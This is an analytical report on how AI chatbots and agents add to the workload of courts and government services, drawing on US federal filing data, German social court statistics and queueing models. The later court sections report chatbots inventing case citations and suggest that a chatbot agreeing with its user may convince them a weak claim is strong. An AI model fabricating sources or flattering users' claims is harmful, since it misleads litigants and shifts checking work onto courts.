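# Bringing AI into Governments and Courts: Capacity, Overload and Capture

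## What it takes for an institution to keep up

People use chatbots such as ChatGPT to write the complaints, lawsuits, appeals and benefit claims they submit to governments, courts and other public bodies. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) uses the term "agentic flooding" for cases where this brings in more or longer requests than a service can handle. The "agents" are AI agents, systems built on a language model that have some autonomy and can use tools such as a browser or email. Officials and judges use similar systems to search files, draft letters and get advice on decisions. Both uses affect an older problem of public administration, how a public body can do the work the law gives it soon enough to be useful and keep control of its own decisions.

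### Institutions and state capacity

An institution is a lasting body with rules and roles, such as a court, a ministry or an ombudsman, whose decisions people accept as authoritative. A court's judgment still binds after the judge retires, and most losing parties pay without being forced to. *How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025) argues that institutions get their power from their ability to adapt within a hierarchy of authority and a framework of roles and rules, while keeping their legitimacy. Adapting can conflict with staying legitimate. A court has to change its procedure to keep up with its caseload, but if it does so carelessly, the losing side may no longer trust the judgment.

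State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it has decided or is legally bound to do. It can shrink without any cuts, because duties grow. Knill, Steinebach and Zink (2025), in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of *Triage Bureaucracy*, report that the average stock of environmental policies in six countries grew by 662% between 1976 and 2020, and the stock of social policies by 28.3%, while staff and money to implement them stagnated at best. They found that this led to "policy triage" rather than a general breakdown of government. Agencies with too much to do rank their tasks, delay some and abandon others. How much an agency does this depends, in their account, on whether politicians can blame it for failures, whether it can obtain more resources, and whether its staff are able and willing to make up the shortfall. Denmark's environmental agency has procedures that require policymakers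 to check whether a new rule is feasible before they enact it. Britain's Environment Agency received new duties while its budget fell.

Triage makes overload hard to see from outside. An inspectorate that has quietly stopped inspecting small sites may have no backlog at all.

### How friction rations demand

Public services have also kept their workload down in a way that few governments would defend aloud. Making a request costs a person time, money, knowledge and effort, and this friction turns many people away. Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014), in *Administrative Burden*, sorted the costs into three kinds:

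- Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a service exists, whether one qualifies and how to apply.
- Compliance costs are the work of filling in forms, supplying documents and answering an office's further demands.
- Psychological costs are the stigma of claiming, the loss of autonomy and the stress of the process.

The effect on demand is large. In the American estimates that Moynihan and colleagues collected, most of them from the decade before their article, nearly everyone entitled to Social Security pensions or Medicare received them. Food stamps reached about two thirds of eligible people, Medicaid 50% to 70%, and unemployment insurance 30% to 60%. Moynihan and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to means-testing, because separating the eligible from the ineligible places more demands on everyone who applies. Some eligible people did not know they could claim. In surveys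 on the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, 43% of eligible people had never heard of it, and reminders from the tax authority produced a 41% increase in take-up among those who had not claimed at first. Others knew about a benefit but chose not to claim it. Of likely eligible people not receiving food stamps, 27% said in a survey that they would not apply, many because they did not want to depend on the government or be seen shopping with the stamps.

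Moynihan and colleagues accept that burdens often serve legitimate public values. Requiring proof of income, for example, keeps out people who have no right to a benefit. But they object that politicians can also raise burdens to shrink a programme without voting to shrink it, and that hardly anyone will notice.

Budgets then come to depend on this friction. Schmitz and colleagues point out that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on historical take-up, which assumes that some entitled people will never apply. AI lowers all three burdens at once. A chatbot can explain eligibility rules in plain words and draft the appeal letter, and a more capable agent could chase the office for the claimant. On the simplest economic model, people apply when the benefit they expect outweighs the burden of applying, so a lighter burden should bring in more applications. Ordinary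 software has had this effect before. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%.

Much of the new demand will come from people who were always entitled to what they are requesting. To that extent the law is finally working as written, but the office still has to process their requests. Schmitz and colleagues distinguish a rise in the number of requests from a rise in the complexity of each one, and the two affect a queue differently.

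### The arithmetic of a backlog

A backlog is the cases an office has received but not yet decided. It grows whenever cases arrive faster than staff can decide them. An office that can decide 100 cases a week and receives 95 keeps up. It would fall behind if the number of cases rose by 10%, if each case took 20% longer, or if both happened.

| Change | Cases arriving per week | Cases the office can decide per week | Backlog growth per week | Backlog growth per year |
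|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% more cases | 104.5 | 100 | 4.5 | 234 |
| Each case takes 20% longer | 95 | 83.3 | 11.7 | about 610 |
| Both | 104.5 | 83.3 | about 21 | about 1,100 |

Longer cases reduce capacity because staff who need 20% more time per case finish only 100/1.2, or 83.3, cases a week. The two changes multiply, so the office in the last row faces 25% more work than it can do. After a year its backlog equals about 13 weeks of work, and a new applicant waits roughly that long before anyone opens the file.

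A backlog takes longer to clear than to build. Suppose that after one such year the office returns to normal, with 95 cases arriving each week and capacity for 100. It can then clear five old cases a week, so the backlog of 1,100 takes 220 weeks, or more than four years, to clear.

People wait even at an office that keeps up, because cases do not arrive evenly. Staff have idle hours in a quiet week and cannot save them for a busy one. The simplest formula in queueing theory gives the average time a case spends in the system, waiting and handling together:

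average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

If an office can handle 100 cases a week and 95 arrive, the average case takes 1/5 of a week, or one working day. If 99 arrive, it takes a full week. A rise in demand of about 4% therefore makes the average case take five times as long and increases the average number of cases in the office from 19 to 99. At 99.9 arrivals a week, the average case takes ten weeks, and at 100 or more there is no stable average because the queue keeps growing.

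The formula assumes that cases arrive randomly and independently, that handling times follow an exponential distribution, and that a single server takes one case at a time. It describes the queue after it has settled into a steady state. A real office has several caseworkers and moves urgent files forward, so the formula should not be used to predict its actual waiting times. But waiting times also climb steeply near full capacity in more realistic models, which matters here because many public services run close to capacity, according to Schmitz and colleagues. Tight budgets and laws requiring low overheads push them there.

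In 2025, for example, the Crown Court, which handles the more serious criminal cases in England and Wales, received 120,693 cases and completed 114,490, a gap of about 6,200, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Courts data* (2026). The number of open cases, which the ministry counts separately, rose by about 6,000 that year. It had been 38,341 at the end of 2019 and reached 80,829 on 30 June 2026.

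Chatbots explain little of the growth in the backlog. It grew most in 2020, well before ChatGPT, when it rose by 19,000 cases, almost half of the whole increase since 2019. The courts received 7% fewer cases that year, but they completed 21% fewer as the pandemic disrupted their work. They have also lost capacity in less visible ways. The share of Crown Court trials that were "ineffective", meaning that they did not go ahead on the scheduled date and needed a new one, rose from 16% in 2019 to 25% in 2025.

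At the 2025 rate of disposals, the open cases amount to between eight and nine months of work, but some cases will wait much longer. Sir Brian Leveson, a retired judge whom the government asked to review the system, found in his *Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* that the most seriously affected courts were listing trials into 2030. Open cases are also getting older: their median age rose by 13 days in the last quarter of 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Criminal court statistics quarterly* (2026). The backlog later had its first quarterly fall since 2023, which barristers welcomed in the Criminal Bar Association's *Crown Court Backlogs Stabilise* (2026), but in the following quarter receipts again slightly exceeded disposals.

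### Assistance, automation and review

An office in this position can discourage requests, for instance with fees, or raise its capacity, for instance with AI. The queueing formula shows why managers find AI tempting. If 99 requests arrive each week, a tool that raises weekly capacity from 100 to 105 cuts the average time from a week to about a sixth of a week. Gains like this are a large part of the argument for faster adoption.

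The result changes if the tool makes mistakes that people contest. Suppose 95 new cases arrive each week and the tool again raises capacity to 105, but one decision in ten now comes back as an appeal or a fresh claim. Including cases that return more than once, the office receives 95/0.9, or about 105.6, cases a week, so it falls behind even though every caseworker has become faster.

How well an office catches such mistakes depends on the role it gives the system. When AI assists, it informs a person who decides. For example, a benefits officer reads a summary of the claim, opens the file and rules on it. When AI automates the decision, its output takes effect unless someone steps in, so a refusal letter is sent by default. Schmitz and colleagues found that governments responding to surges with AI mostly chose tools for a single step of the process, and note that the law often forbids fully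 automated decisions.

Human review means having an AI output checked by a person who has the time, knowledge and authority to reject it. Time is the easiest of these to lose. A caseworker who decides 100 cases in a 40-hour week has 24 minutes for each. If software prepares 400 draft decisions and she has to sign them all in the same week, she has six minutes for each. She still formally makes every decision, but an office can move from assistance to automation in this way without changing its rules.

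### Collapse and capture

Institutional collapse means that an institution still exists but can no longer do its job in time to be useful, or that people no longer believe it when it does. Knill and colleagues, writing early in Donald Trump's second term, give the example of the US Agency for International Development, which lost more than 90% of its staff. The administration nominally spared PEPFAR, an anti-AIDS programme that the agency helped to run, but the programme could not function because the system that paid out its money was gone. This case did not involve overload, and it shows that governments can also cause collapse by choice. Leveson warned of a slower collapse through backlog when he said, as The Independent reported, that the English criminal justice system "stands on the brink of collapse", though the Crown Court still completes more than 100,000 cases a year.

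Capture is control of an institution's decisions by a narrow interest, such as a supplier, a faction or a single leader. For example, a taxi licensing board whose members all own taxi firms might reject every new competitor. The board could still answer its post within a week and follow its procedures exactly, so measures of speed and backlog would not reveal the problem. With AI, a supplier is most likely to gain this kind of control through vendor dependence, which means relying on one company's system so heavily that leaving, inspecting or overruling it becomes impractical. An office that buys a system in a hurry to avoid collapse is in a weak position to negotiate terms that protect its ability to do these things.

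### Two speeds

Ballesteros argues in *Learning as infrastructure* (2025) that most bureaucracies developed to be accountable and predictable in fairly stable conditions. They change slowly as a result. According to the Bar Council's *Leveson's Independent Review of Criminal Courts* (2025), the government announced the Leveson review in 2024, received its first part in July 2025 and responded with proposals that December. It therefore took at least eleven months to reach a proposal for changing the law. Schmitz and colleagues estimate that redesigning a service can take years.

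METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted in the time they take a human. That length had been doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, it doubles three times in an annual budget cycle and six times in a two-year procurement. METR's November 2026 update found some abilities still growing exponentially, with models weaker on work that calls for judgment. The rate for office work may be much lower. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points to data from inside OpenAI and Google that show far slower growth on real tasks. METR's own researchers, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, concede in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities are getting harder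 to measure. But even if the length doubled only once a year, it would quadruple during a two-year procurement, and a ministry would receive a system specified for the older models.

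## US federal courts and lawsuits written with chatbots

US federal courts keep a record of every civil case they receive, so researchers can measure how chatbots have affected the courts' workload. Anyone may sue in these courts without a lawyer. A person who does so, called a self-represented or "pro se" litigant, has to write a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit. The complaint must show why a federal court may hear the case, name the legal basis of the claim and give enough facts to make it plausible. Few people could manage this alone. For two decades, the share of non-prisoner civil cases involving a self-represented litigant stayed at about one in nine.

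### How many people now sue without a lawyer

In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) analysed more than 4.5 million non-prisoner civil cases from fiscal 2005 onwards and 46 million entries from their dockets, the courts' running lists of every document and order in a case. They excluded prisoners, who file under different rules, and mass litigation, in which one faulty product can lead to thousands of suits at once.

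The self-represented share was 11.6% in fiscal 2022 and 11.4% in 2023, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025, the year ending that September. The share stayed flat for almost a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Self-represented cases rose 79%, from an average of 23,210 a year before ChatGPT to 41,490, and made up 59% of the growth in all civil filings. Cases with lawyers did not fall, which suggests that many of the new filers would otherwise have stayed out of court. Some may still have dropped their lawyers, if new represented cases replaced theirs.

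Almost all of the increase came from people who sued. Cases with a self-represented plaintiff nearly doubled, from an average of 19,705 a year to 39,167, while cases with only a self-represented defendant fell from 4,650 to 3,896. The rise was also national, and in all but six states the 2025 count was higher than in any year before ChatGPT.

Shah and Levy sorted 86 legal categories by how often people had represented themselves in the past. The self-represented share rose sharply in the upper group, which they called "simple", and hardly changed in the lower group, which they called "complex". The simple group includes civil rights, where 51% of cases were already self-represented, foreclosure (31%) and employment discrimination (18%). The complex group includes insurance (5%), product liability (4%) and patents (3%). Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found a similar pattern in about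 2.8 million filings. The share of civil rights plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 28.2% to 35.6%, while the share in intellectual property cases rose by only 0.14 percentage points.

Shah and Levy explain this with a small economic model. Let V be what a lawyer is worth to a litigant, counting both the better expected result and the effort saved, and let p be the lawyer's price. People represent themselves when V is below p. A chatbot makes self-help easier and so lowers V by some amount a, which means that people whose V lay between p and p + a now go without a lawyer. If F(x) is the proportion of litigants whose V is below x, the self-represented share of a case type changes by

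F(p + a) − F(p)

The change is large in the kinds of cases where many people were already close to going without a lawyer, and small in patent cases, where a lawyer is usually worth far more than the fee.

### More filings in each case

Shah and Levy's paper is the source of both figures in circulation for the rise in docket activity, 158% and 64%. Both compare the number of docket entries per court from self-represented cases in their first 180 days with the average before ChatGPT. The increase averaged 64% from late 2022 to mid-2025 and reached 158% in the second quarter of 2025, the latest quarter for which Shah and Levy could follow cases for the full 180 days. Most of the growth came in 2025, so the 64% average understates the current level.

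The 158% increase reflects both more cases and more entries per case. Entries per self-represented case rose 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3. The number of such cases per court must therefore have risen by about 87%, since 1.87 × 1.38 is about 2.58. Entries per case rose from 16.4 to 24.3 in simple cases but stayed at about 19 in complex ones. Lawyers are also filing more, with entries per represented case rising from 18.2 to 22.5. These figures cover 54 of the 94 district courts, and those 54 handle about 80% of self-represented cases.

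An entry is a rough measure of work, because a one-line scheduling notice counts as much as a 50-page motion. Defence lawyers complain mostly about the long documents. *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs* (Colbert, 2026) describes complaints that combine old legal templates with AI-written insertions. They look professional enough to need a full response, which takes a long time to write because they contain so many errors and inapplicable laws.

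### How the cases end

Cases are taking no longer than before. About the same proportion of self-represented cases finish within 180 days as in 2015–2019, and Shah and Levy found the same general trend in cases with lawyers.

They had to avoid a statistical trap to establish this. Suppose half of all cases take six months and half take 18. Among cases that began a year ago, only the short ones have finished, so a naive average of finished cases would suggest that courts had become much faster. Shah and Levy therefore compared only cases that had all had the same time to finish. Their figures for outcomes use the same rule, and cover self-represented cases that ended within 180 days:

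| How the case ended | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| The judge dismissed it | about 60% | 63% |
| The parties settled | about 20% | 23% |
| The self-represented side lost | 19% | 13% |
| The self-represented side won | under 1% | under 1% |

The number of cases that finished within 180 days roughly doubled, but the mix of results stayed much the same, with the share of dismissals rising by three percentage points. If easier drafting had mainly attracted hopeless claims, that share should have risen much more.

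### Complaints that look AI-written

Cohen-Sasson, a legal scholar at the University of Miami, compared 12,842 complaints filed by self-represented litigants in fiscal 2018–2025 and matched 97% of them to court records. The complaints came from civil rights and "other statutory" cases, two categories where self-representation had risen strongly.

He could not observe who had used a chatbot, so he scored each complaint on three features that earlier research had linked to AI writing: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. He flagged a complaint if its average rank across the three was above the 75th percentile. Because some people wrote like this before ChatGPT existed, the relevant measure is the increase in the flagged share over that baseline. The share rose by 13.9 percentage points among freely written complaints and 4.3 points among those on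 standard court forms, which leave less room for a chatbot's prose.

The flagged complaints cited more law, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words against 4.4 in unflagged complaints from the same period, but they did worse in court. Among freely written complaints whose cases had ended, judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged ones and 53.6% of the others. Of the flagged cases, 47.8% ended before the defendant had answered, compared with 39.0% of the others. The plaintiffs' win rate was 6.4% in flagged cases and 8.4% in the others, but only 47 flagged cases had a clear judgment for either side, so a gap of this size could easily be chance.

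This is compatible with the stable outcomes that Shah and Levy found, because flagged complaints were about 18% of the ended cases in Cohen-Sasson's comparison (406 of 2,317). If 18% of cases have a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher than the rest, the overall rate rises by only about 1.3 points.

Cohen-Sasson suggests three reasons for the gap. Chatbots are good at formal legal prose and citations, while federal judges look for specific facts that make a claim plausible. Easier drafting may also bring in weaker cases. And a chatbot that tends to agree with its user may persuade them that a weak claim is strong. In Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, he calls the effort that drafting used to take a "friction filter", and adds that a lawyer might have discouraged the person from suing. His data cannot separate these explanations. They also don't show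 whether the same person would have done better without a chatbot, since people who use one may have had weaker cases to begin with.

Habitual litigants do not explain the new filings well. The plaintiff's name was new to the sample in 79.4% of flagged complaints, compared with 70.2% of unflagged ones, though some of these plaintiffs may have sued elsewhere. Plaintiffs with female names were slightly more common in flagged complaints (19.7% against 15.0%), but this result was borderline.

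Poverty was also a poor predictor of whether a complaint was flagged. Courts waive the filing fee, $405 in federal court, for people who cannot afford it, and flagged complaints were about as likely as others to come with a waiver. The proportion of all self-represented cases with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%, but the total number of cases grew so much that the number of people with waivers probably rose by around 30%, judging by Cohen-Sasson's quarterly averages.

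### Did chatbots cause the rise?

Everyone with an internet connection gained access to ChatGPT at the same time, so researchers have no group of courts or litigants without it to use as a comparison. They can only compare each court with its own past, and Shah and Levy therefore say that they have not identified a causal effect.

Cohen-Sasson's main method also cannot separate ChatGPT's effect from that of anything else that began to change around the same time. He fitted a trend line to the quarters before ChatGPT and let its level and slope change afterwards. The level did not jump significantly, but the slope rose by 0.73 percentage points a quarter, which left the final quarter about eight points above the old trend. One would expect this gradual acceleration if people were slowly learning to use a new tool.

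Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes two other causes. American household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people in financial trouble are more likely to end up in court and less able to pay a lawyer. The Trump administration also cut back federal enforcement of consumer and civil rights law in 2025, which may have left people to sue for themselves. The first cause is a stronger objection to Shah and Levy's argument than they acknowledge. In their model, p rises if lawyers become less affordable, and a rise of a in p changes the self-represented share by F(p + a) − F(p), the same amount as a better chatbot would. The concentration in simple cases therefore does not show whether chatbots improved or people became less able to pay a lawyer.

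Other parts of the data fit these explanations less well. People who fall behind on their debts usually come to court as defendants, and the number of cases in which only the defendant was self-represented fell. Hardship could still lead people to sue, for example homeowners trying to stop a foreclosure. The enforcement cuts could explain part of the jump in 2025, but not how the rise began. The number of self-represented cases had already reached 31,478 in fiscal 2024, which ended before Trump took office, and about 45% of the increase over the old average had happened by then.

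Estimates of how much self-represented filings rose during the last recession are too far apart to be conclusive. The Georgetown response reports a 42% rise between 2008 and 2012. Law360 Pulse, citing the federal courts' administrative office, reports a rise of nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013.

Shah and Levy also looked for AI text directly, by running 200 random complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026 through Pangram, a commercial detector. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019–2022, then two of the 200 from 2023, seven from 2024, 21 from 2025 and 36 from early 2026. The 2026 figure is 18%, though with a sample of 200 the true share could plausibly be from 13% to 24%.

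The Georgetown response objects that the benchmark behind Pangram did not include legal text, and that detectors wrongly flag people writing in a second language and miss AI text that has been paraphrased. Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which largely answers the first objection because those were legal texts. It answers the second only if the people who file have not changed. Missed paraphrases would make the true share of AI text higher than the measured one. A more serious limitation is that the sample mixed complaints by lawyers with those by self-represented people, and probably contained too few of the latter. The Georgetown response mistakenly describes all 1,600 complaints as self-represented filings. The test shows that AI text has spread through federal complaints, but it cannot show that self-represented people use it more than lawyers do.

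Even a perfect detector of AI writing could not show whether someone would have sued without a chatbot. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts told Law360 Pulse that nobody has been able to answer that question. Visible AI writing is also less common than the size of the surge suggests. By Cohen-Sasson's counts, the excess over the old average makes up about 35% of self-represented filings since ChatGPT, but his net measure of AI-like drafting is only 13.9 points even in freely written complaints. Either the detectors miss many people who used a chatbot for advice or light editing, or something else is causing a substantial share of the new cases. Chatbots very likely contributed to the rise, given its timing, its national spread and the growth of AI text, but neither study can show how much.

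### Wider access or a heavier burden

The Georgetown response also rejects the word "burden". It points out that self-represented people now lose 13% of their cases, down from 19%, and settle 23%, up from 20%, and suggests that AI may be helping them. It leaves out that dismissals rose from 60% to 63%, but dismissals and losses together still fell from about 79% to 76%, a small improvement.

The raw numbers better support the case for wider access. Settlements of self-represented cases within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. Dismissals rose by about 1,300 a quarter over the same period. Court records do not show what the settlements were worth. Some may have corrected a real wrong, while in others the defendant may have paid a small sum to avoid answering hundreds of pages.

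The federal court in Vermont used to receive about 45 self-represented cases a year, but in fiscal 2024 it received 1,121. Nearly all the new cases came from immigrants who had waited, some for years, for a decision on a green card or similar application and wanted a judge to order the agency to decide. A guide on Reddit advised them to draft the petition with Microsoft Copilot, pay a freelance lawyer $150 to check it, and file in Vermont, which had a reputation for speed. Shah and Levy regard the individual cases as legitimate, but together they in effect moved one slow agency's backlog to a small court.

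AI can also help people pursue lawsuits that no lawyer will take. Nan Zhong, a software manager, told Law360 Pulse that he approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations before suing four universities that had rejected his son. He wrote the complaints with AI and has since partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the suits. Another plaintiff filed five or six very long amended complaints, and the court threw out her whole case. The opposing lawyer suspected that she had used AI and thought she would have recovered something if she had had a lawyer.

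A committee of the Colorado Judicial Branch (2026) states the principle behind the Georgetown reply more carefully, saying that self-represented people "are not problems to be efficiently processed", but that formal access without real capability is not meaningful access. By that standard, the federal figures show a large gain in formal access and a modest, uncertain gain in what people obtain from the courts.

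### Invented citations

Chatbots sometimes make up court decisions. Slaw's *The Inevitability of AI in Court* (2025) describes a self-represented person in British Columbia, Canada, who asked Microsoft Copilot for legal research and received ten cases, nine of which did not exist. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations, from both lawyers and self-represented people, and the number has grown every year.

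Newer models still invent citations, and the rate has not fallen steadily. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight successive default models of ChatGPT and checked over 8,000 citations. The early models invented about 25% of their citations. A mid-2024 version of GPT-4o invented 1.23%, but GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented 6.57%. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

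Self-represented people are poorly equipped to do that checking, because they usually have no subscription to a legal database and may not know that chatbots invent cases. The work then falls to opposing lawyers, clerks and judges. Liu and colleagues tested whether AI could do it instead. Their best system, built on GPT-5, caught 84.4% of the false citations they had planted in real briefs. But its overall score implies that around six in ten of its alarms were false, so a clerk would still have to look up everything it flagged.

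### What judges are doing

Judges' experience varies. Chief Judge Renée Marie Bumb reported in Law360 that non-prisoner self-represented filings in New Jersey were more than 80% higher in the first 11 months of 2026 than in 2024, while the number of judges and staff had not grown. In Washington, D.C., such cases have doubled since 2019 and make up nearly a third of civil cases in 2026, but Chief Judge James Boasberg has not noticed a significant increase on his own docket. He finds the filings longer but somewhat more coherent, and the only invented citations he has seen came from lawyers. Judge Wilson, of a state court in Washington State, used to receive one or two motions from a self-represented person and can now receive ten in 20 minutes. She would prefer that people write two or three pages explaining who they are and what they want.

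The best-known case arose from a divorce in Minnesota. Donald Sauve sued his former wife, her lawyer and a state judge. The federal court dismissed his handwritten complaint within a month for lack of jurisdiction. According to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*, he returned three months later with a complaint he had written with ChatGPT and Claude, plus 50 further filings. Staff had to read and enter each one before Judge Patrick Schiltz dismissed the case again in a 14-page ruling. Schiltz ordered that any further filings from Sauve would be "shredded without any additional notice".

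An order like this limits one person's filings after the damage is done. Some states also keep lists of "vexatious litigants", people who repeatedly bring meritless or harassing suits and who generally need a judge's permission to file again. Law360 reports that additions to California's list in 2026 were already more than double the 2022 total, and that additions in Texas had nearly tripled. Florida's tenfold increase is at least partly due to a 2025 law that widened the definition. A longer list may mean that more people are abusing the courts, or that judges have become less patient with those who do.

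Courts have tried penalties as well. In January 2026, the federal appeals court in Chicago warned that accuracy and honesty still matter in filings by self-represented people, according to Thubron's *People without lawyers are using AI to flood courts with lawsuits*. Judges often order people who file meritless AI-written suits to pay the other side's legal costs, according to Futurism's *MIT Expert Warns Courts "Will Basically Have to Grind to a Halt"*. Liu and colleagues found that penalties have grown heavier because lighter ones did not deter people, but that they come late and judges apply them unevenly. Penalties also do little to deter someone with no money, such as Sauve, who was living in his car when he said he planned to file again.

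Canadian judges have become more open about limiting the time they spend on AI-generated arguments. In October 2026, Justice Susan Griffin of the British Columbia Court of Appeal ruled on a case in which a self-represented man had prepared his submissions with AI. *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings* (Mach, 2026) reports that Griffin wrote that judges will not always have time to explain at length why such an argument is baseless. Shorter explanations save time, but a litigant who honestly believed the chatbot may never learn what was wrong with the argument.

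### Does "collapse" describe this?

Schiltz has called the trend "an existential threat to the federal courts". The law professor Yonathan Arbel told Law360 that the strain on capacity is "a code red for the legal system", though Arbel (2025) had argued that courts could preserve the gains in access by adopting AI carefully themselves. Shah's paper describes the courts as "not yet visibly buckling", but he told the Washington Post, as Futurism reports, that they would have to "grind to a halt" if they could not manage the surge.

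On the measurements so far, the federal courts are strained but not collapsing. They are handling far more documents with almost the same number of judges, and only Congress can create more judgeships. But the share of cases they finish in a given time has held steady, whereas in a collapsing court it would shrink. Even in fiscal 2025, self-represented cases were only a sixth of the non-prisoner civil docket, and total civil filings were about 14% above the old average.

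Shah and Levy could follow cases for 180 days only if the cases began by mid-2025, so their results do not cover the further growth that Bumb reports. Judges may also be keeping pace by giving each filing less attention, as overloaded agencies do when they triage. Dockets would not show this because they do not record how long anyone spent reading.

Later figures will be hard to interpret because other caseloads are growing too. The Denver Focal's *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026) reports that the chief magistrate judge in Colorado expects civil filings to double in 2026, partly because of AI-assisted suits and petitions from people in immigration detention. Shah and Levy expect a larger effect in state and local courts because these handle more than 90% of American civil cases and have lower fees and simpler rules, but they have only begun to collect the data.

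## Complaints, information requests and benefit claims in eleven countries

Few public bodies publish records as complete as those of the US federal courts, so evidence on whether other services face a similar surge comes largely from reports by officials and journalists. Schmitz and colleagues searched for such reports in 12 countries and found 84 potential cases of agentic flooding in 11 of them.

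A surge meets the paper's definition only if AI agents cause it and it substantially strains the service. The paper counts ordinary chatbots as agents because most can now use tools such as web search. It also defines "government service" broadly, to include lawsuits, public consultations and freedom of information requests as well as benefits.

"Quantitative flooding" is a rise in the number of requests, and "qualitative flooding" is a rise in the complexity of each request. The difference matters when a government chooses a remedy, because limiting each person to one complaint doesn't stop someone from submitting an 80-page complaint.

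AI can make requests more valuable to applicants as well as easier to write. A complete application brings in the full benefit, much as a good tax adviser gets a client the full refund. Claims firms have long submitted template claims for delayed flights and personal injuries in return for a share of the payout, and AI makes each claim cheaper to produce. A hostile group could also send requests just to overwhelm an office.

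### How the researchers found the cases

For each country, Schmitz and colleagues looked at the same 13 areas of government, such as tax, health and immigration. A language model with web search suggested services that AI might be flooding, 2,288 in all. Schmitz removed 78 of them. Language models then researched each remaining service and criticised the resulting record, for up to five rounds, before Schmitz decided whether to keep it. He rejected almost all of them. To stay in, a case had to meet three criteria:

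- AI could plausibly make this kind of request cheaper in some specific way, for example by drafting a complaint that people can submit online.
- Official statements or another good source show that demand has changed in a way that fits this mechanism. A rising curve was not enough by itself.
- The public body, or a reputable outside source, attributes the change to AI.

Officials themselves named AI in 58 of the 84 cases. The other 26 rest only on outside sources, such as news outlets and professional journals.

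Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge that this design cannot show whether AI caused any of the surges or how large its effect was, so the causal half of their definition remains untested. Only 25 of the cases include volume figures, and some of those series start rising before ChatGPT's release. Finding 84 cases among 2,288 candidates also does not show how common flooding is, because the researchers asked the model for services that were likely to be affected and excluded any surge that nobody had publicly blamed on AI.

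They argue that any other explanation would require many sources in different countries to have made the same mistake independently. But these judgments may not be independent, because officials read the same news about AI, and an office with a growing backlog may prefer to blame chatbots rather than its own management. A judge can reliably report that a letter cites rulings that do not exist, but knows much less about why the total number of letters went up.

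### Mostly longer letters

Requests became more complex in 76 of the 84 cases and more numerous in 50, with both happening in 42. In 87% of cases, AI contributed by making legally sophisticated text easy to produce. People submitted almost all of this text by hand, and Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence of AI agents working through government websites on their own.

This may partly reflect what officials can notice. They can often recognise a chatbot's prose in a long letter, but a correctly completed web form looks the same whether a person or an agent filled it in. An office that receives more of these forms sees only that the total has risen, which could have many causes.

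Courts and legal services account for 19 of the cases, regulatory complaints for ten, and benefits for nine. A surge can consist largely of informal requests. Berlin's data protection authority received 8,436 submissions in the first 11 months of 2025, an increase that heise online's *Berlin Data Protection Authority* attributes to chatbots. Of these, 2,644 were formal complaints and 5,772 came from people who wanted advice, for example on how to have their data deleted.

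### German social courts

Germany's social courts hear disputes about benefits, pensions, health insurance and disability. Schmitz and colleagues report that some of these courts largely attribute a 55% rise in caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims. The courts' own statistics suggest that a rise of this size applies to urgent applications, a small part of the caseload, rather than to the whole caseload.

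Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026), the annual report of a court serving about 2.3 million people, reports that an ordinary claim took 13.65 months on average. Someone who cannot wait that long, perhaps because a jobcentre has refused to pay their rent, can apply for a provisional order, but must show that the matter is urgent and that their claim is more likely than not to be justified. These applications took 1.65 months on average.

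Duisburg received 1,080 urgent applications in 2025, 53.2% more than in 2024. Ordinary claims rose by 10.2%, and the total caseload by 13.4%, from 9,570 to 10,850. A survey by a judges' journal, reported in Bindra's *Klagen mit KI-Hilfe*, found a similar pattern nationally, with urgent applications up 47% and ordinary claims up 10%. Hesse's social courts reported a larger rise in their total caseload, of almost 20% (Sozialgerichtsbarkeit Hessen, 2026).

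The increases started from a low level. In North Rhine-Westphalia, the state that includes Duisburg, ordinary claims fell from 89,384 in 2018 to 60,671 in 2024, then rose to 66,308 in 2025, according to Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026). Urgent applications about basic income support at Duisburg rose by 45% to 728 in 2025, but were still below the 1,273 recorded in 2016.

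The court also lost judges, going from the equivalent of 31.3 full-time judges in 2024 to 29.4 in 2025. New cases per judge therefore rose by 21%, from 306 to 369, about the 2020 level.

The state's backlog of ordinary claims grew by 4.3% in 2025, to 84,702, mainly because the courts completed fewer claims. They completed 62,755, down from 66,029 in 2024, which was almost as many as they received in 2025. Urgent applications may be part of the reason, since judges have to deal with them first. At Duisburg, judges issued 387 orders in urgent proceedings, up from 246, and 574 judgments, down from 636. Having fewer judges also contributed to the fall in judgments. The court in Detmold, in the same state, received 11.3% more cases and still reduced its backlog by 1.4%, according to *Geschäftsentwicklung des Sozialgerichts Detmold im Jahr 2025*.

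### Why people turn to chatbots, and what else is driving the rise

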